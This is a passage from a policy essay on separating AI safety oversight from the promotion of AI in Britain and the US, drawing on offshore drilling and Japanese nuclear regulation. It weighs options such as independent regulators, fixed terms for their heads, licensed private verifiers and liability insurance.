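Ministers can still want growth that never appears in their own department's accounts. Kendall (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee about how her department would measure success in fields such as AI and turn research spending into growth. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) uses OECD estimates to suggest that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. This forecast is for the whole economy rather than government revenue, but the gain is large enough to make a minister reluctant to upset AI companies.

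National competition is probably a stronger pressure in AI than it was offshore or in Japan. Governments wanted oil and nuclear power for energy security, but nobody defended drilling the Macondo well on the grounds that China would otherwise drill it first. *UK AI Regulation Risks Cutting Britain Off Frontier Models* (Mills, 2026) reports that Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said on December 6, 2026 that laws to slow AI development would harm the economy and cut the country off from the most advanced models. He also argued that no country could restrain the US-China race by passing such a law alone.

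He may be right, and a law giving AISI access to models would not have to slow anyone down. But officials can use the same argument against any test that takes a few weeks, because a competitor could use that time to get ahead.

This pressure may already have reached a regulator outside AI. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* notes that President Trump's 2025 orders asked the NRC to consult the Energy and Defense departments about radiation limits. The institute argues that both departments have an incentive to speed up AI adoption, which needs a lot of electricity.

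AI also has few leading companies, and they employ most of the people who understand the technology. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel warns that such companies can overwhelm a regulator with complex information or share only the evidence that suits them. MMS and NISA were vulnerable in the same way, but AI changes faster, so an agency's knowledge may soon be out of date. Because a government has only a handful of large AI companies to test, buy from and attract, each one also matters more to it.

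Anthropic's dealings with Britain show how these roles can overlap. When the UK government renamed AISI in 2025, it published a statement from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said he looked forward to exploring how the company's AI could help government agencies, and he promised to keep working with AISI on testing. The government was therefore relying on a possible supplier's cooperation to test that supplier's products.

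People move between government and AI companies too. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). ARIA doesn't regulate AI, so the case is closer to that of the retired METI officials who joined power companies than an inspector seeking a job at a company he inspects.

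### A missing rule and a compromised one

NISA did not make TEPCO improve its poor tsunami defenses, even though the METI minister had legal authority over safety at Fukushima Daiichi. If AISI found a dangerous flaw in a model and the company released it anyway, AISI would not have been lax in the same way, because Parliament never gave it the power to stop a release.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework. For example, the framework provides no statutory access to models, does not require incident reporting and gives no power to halt the use of a model. Making AISI independent would close none of these gaps, because separation is a remedy for a regulator that has rules but applies them badly under pressure. Parliament would have to pass new rules to close them.

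The difference also affects how much the public can rely on each body's work. When even a lax regulator licenses a plant, it officially declares the plant safe enough to run. A voluntary test includes no such declaration, although companies can present it as one.

A conflict of interest can still explain why a rule is missing, since the ministers who promote an industry often decide whether to propose rules for it. Showing this would take evidence that someone proposed a rule and that promoters blocked it because of its effect on the industry. The long delay to MMS's safety management rule comes close to meeting that test. Britain's promised AI bill is also late, but the reason is not public. South Korea's grace period on fines is a clearer case of a ministry that promotes AI choosing not to use a power it already has.

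Separating promotion from regulation becomes more urgent when a testing body gains legal powers. If Congress let CAISI block releases while the commerce secretary could still direct its decisions, the center would be in much the same position as NISA.

### Objections to the comparison

Unlike offshore drilling and nuclear power, AI has few agreed safety standards, and a separate regulator couldn't enforce a limit that nobody had defined. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work comparing the AI and nuclear fields, lists AI's possibly ambiguous safety goals among the problems regulators would face, along with its "black box" nature and companies' control of the technology.

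But standards were not always clear in nuclear power either. Japan's 2006 guide gave no tsunami height. When a rule is that vague, more depends on the official who interprets it, so it matters more whether that official answers to a promoter. The lack of standards is a good reason to expect less from a new AI regulator, but it doesn't make a dual mandate safer.

Some defenders of the present arrangement worry that a separate body would lose influence. In a letter on November 29, 2026, AISI told Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reports that he quoted the letter to MPs the next day and promised to publish it. A regulator outside the center of government might have waited much longer for his attention.

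Separation can give safety officials more regular access to political leaders, as the creation of BSEE did. AISI's influence also depends on whether the prime minister wants to hear from it. Its access to models is a more serious problem, because the US government could still block that access.

Another objection is that political pressure also reaches independent regulators such as the NRC. The AI Now Institute reports that a 2025 order let the White House budget office oversee the NRC's rulemaking. Trump also fired one of its commissioners that year.

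Formal independence offers less protection in the United States than Congress intended in 1974. It can still make interference easier to see, because the president had to sign an order and fire a commissioner to do it. By contrast, CAISI staff had to take down a May 2026 announcement of testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that nobody told them why. Voters, courts and Congress can challenge a published order more easily than a private instruction to delete a web page.

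Promoters also have reason to fear a disaster, because an AI catastrophe could destroy public trust and bring much stricter laws. A minister who wants growth should therefore want some safety too. METI had the same reason to be careful, but it had little effect while a disaster seemed remote. Fear of a disaster should have more effect where smaller incidents are frequent, so ministers may be more careful about AI hacking, which has already caused public alarm, than about dangers that have not yet occurred.

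The National Interest (2025) draws a lesson for AI from the 1954 law that opened nuclear power to private companies under one federal regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission. It praises the law and credits that framework with decades of safe innovation, but most of those decades came after Congress broke up the commission in 1974.

A dual mandate is easier to defend for an international agency than for a national regulator, which can rely on law. An international agency can offer technology to persuade a government to accept inspections that nobody could force on it. The IAEA both promotes nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites, even though the Convention on Nuclear Safety asks countries to separate promotion from regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international AI agency that would also do both.

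### Proposals for separating AI oversight from promotion

The most ambitious proposal is an independent regulator with its own statute. In September 2026 Open Rights Group, a British campaign organization, called for a watchdog that could block uses of AI, require audits, and answer to Parliament instead of ministers (MLex, *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group*, 2026). Such a watchdog would address both the missing powers and the minister's control. *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) describes a more modest statutory AI Authority that would coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them.

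A new regulator would take years to build and would compete with AISI for the same few experts. It could also duplicate the work of regulators that already cover medicine or finance. A member of the House of Lords who served in the previous government opposed a single AI regulator in a June debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He wanted existing regulators to balance AI safety principles against their duties on growth and innovation.

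That alternative would spread the dual mandate across many agencies. In *New rules?*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Smakman and Davies (2024) examined British regulators that already have a dual mandate and concluded that duties to promote innovation or competitiveness can compromise safety without bringing much public benefit. Some experts told them that Britain's medicines regulator had started to put companies' needs ahead of patients' safety.

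The evidence supports caution about giving safety regulators a duty to promote growth, but it doesn't prove that such a duty weakens safety. It comes largely from interviews and from studies of accelerated drug approval, where about two-thirds of the drugs did no better than existing treatments and safety problems were more common. Regulators also speed up approvals because patients are dying, so a growth duty can't be the only cause of these problems. Financial regulators try to limit the conflict by ranking growth below their main objectives. An AI law could do the same if legislators insisted on a growth duty.

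A fixed term is meant to make a regulator's head harder to remove. The National Commission proposed one for offshore safety, and one could also help in AI, where the White House removed CAISI's director after four days. For Canada's AI bill, Sam Andrey suggested that Parliament appoint the commissioner. However, a fixed term may keep a government from replacing a poor leader, which matters in a field that changes this quickly. In the United States, the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on removals also makes it doubtful that a fixed term would stop a president from firing the regulator's head.

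Reporting directly to the legislature, which Open Rights Group also wants, would make it harder for a minister to withhold a finding. MPs learned of AISI's November letter because Burnham chose to read it to them. If AISI had a duty to report to MPs, they would not depend on his choice. Some findings could help attackers, so the testers would need to give a few lawmakers a confidential version. Legislators can also neglect safety, as Congress did when it focused more on MMS's revenue than on its regulation.

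Aviation has another safeguard, an accident investigator separate from both the airlines and their regulator. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation, companies tend to suppress incident reports and regulators tend to politicize them. A similar investigator for AI incidents could criticize the regulator as well as the company. But it would be another small agency that needs scarce experts, and it would have little to investigate unless companies were required to report incidents.

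Governments can also move a testing body to another ministry, as Britain did. This helps if the old ministry was the main source of pressure and the new one has less interest in growth. The British move did not meet the second condition. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the abolition of the technology department a mistake and warned that such reorganizations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds and distract staff from their work.

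American proposals mostly keep AI testing in the Commerce Department. One draft bill would take CAISI out of NIST but leave it under the commerce secretary, so the separation would only be between agencies within the same department. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes putting more AI science in the department, partly to advance exports. That could give CAISI better technical support, but it would also tie the department's research more closely to promotion.

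Industry funding could protect a regulator from annual budget cuts, which are a serious risk for a body as small as CAISI. Smakman and Davies recommend more public spending or levies on industry to fund regulators properly. They also report the complaint that fees give companies leverage over the agencies they pay. The danger is greatest when an agency earns a fee for each review, because this gives it a reason to please the companies it reviews. A compulsory levy is safer, but there are so few large AI companies that losing one could still leave the regulator short of money.

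Japan's no-return rule is the best-known limit on staff movement. A similar rule for AI would stop testers from going back to jobs in promotion, but it wouldn't address the more common temptation, a job at an AI company. Von Knebel cites mixed evidence on how that prospect affects regulators. Some studies find that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tough, while others find that commissioners who later join an industry become friendlier to it in their last year in office. Long bans on such jobs also deter recruits. A narrower rule could remove people from work involving a company as soon as they discuss a job there.

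### Licensed private verifiers

Some scholars would give much of the regulatory work to private organizations. The government would set the required level of safety and license competing verifiers to check whether companies met it. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Gillian Hadfield developed this idea as "regulatory markets," and Dean Ball has argued for a version he calls "private governance." Supporters hope that private verifiers will keep up with the technology better than a government agency could.

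In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. It would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal officials. Connecticut has already passed a law to set up a pilot program with up to five verifiers. Their approval would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully shield it from liability.

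Private verification could ease the government's shortage of expertise, but it would create a conflict of interest under most of these plans because developers would choose and pay the organizations that judge them. A strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one. The FAA's reliance on Boeing employees had a similar weakness, although the verifiers would work for organizations separate from the developers.

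The bill has some protections against this. A federal official would set rules on conflicts of interest and funding, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that GAO would report each year on whether verifiers remained independent of the AI industry. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for the model, stresses that the government could revoke the license of a verifier whose work failed in practice.

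The threat of losing a license should work well for common failures. It is much weaker for rare disasters, because even a neglectful company will probably go years without one. During that time, a lenient verifier could earn fees without anyone having good evidence against it. The licensing office would have to repeat some tests itself, so it would still need experts. It could also assign verifiers to companies instead of letting them choose.

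What the verifiers check also matters. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress’s best* explains that they would judge whether a company's safety framework was adequate if followed, and a separate auditor would certify that the company followed it. But a supporter of an earlier draft promised "an independent crash test of the products themselves" in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. MMS had approved BP's spill plan, which proved nearly useless, so reviewing a plan is a poor substitute for testing the model.

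Using private verifiers would not necessarily separate promotion from government oversight either. Transformer reports that the earlier draft would have let CAISI license them while it remained inside the Commerce Department. The secretary who promotes AI exports would then have supervised the office that decided which verifiers could stay in business.

In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Government standards would leave companies and their verifiers less room to choose an easy standard, but officials would have to write rules for a technology they often understand less well than the companies do.

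AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a company loses its own money. This is a better incentive, but it applies only to losses up to the policy limit. Suppose a company has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and its insurance covers $1 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year in total, but only $1 million for the insurer. The insurer would have reason to check the company's safety, but far less than the public has.
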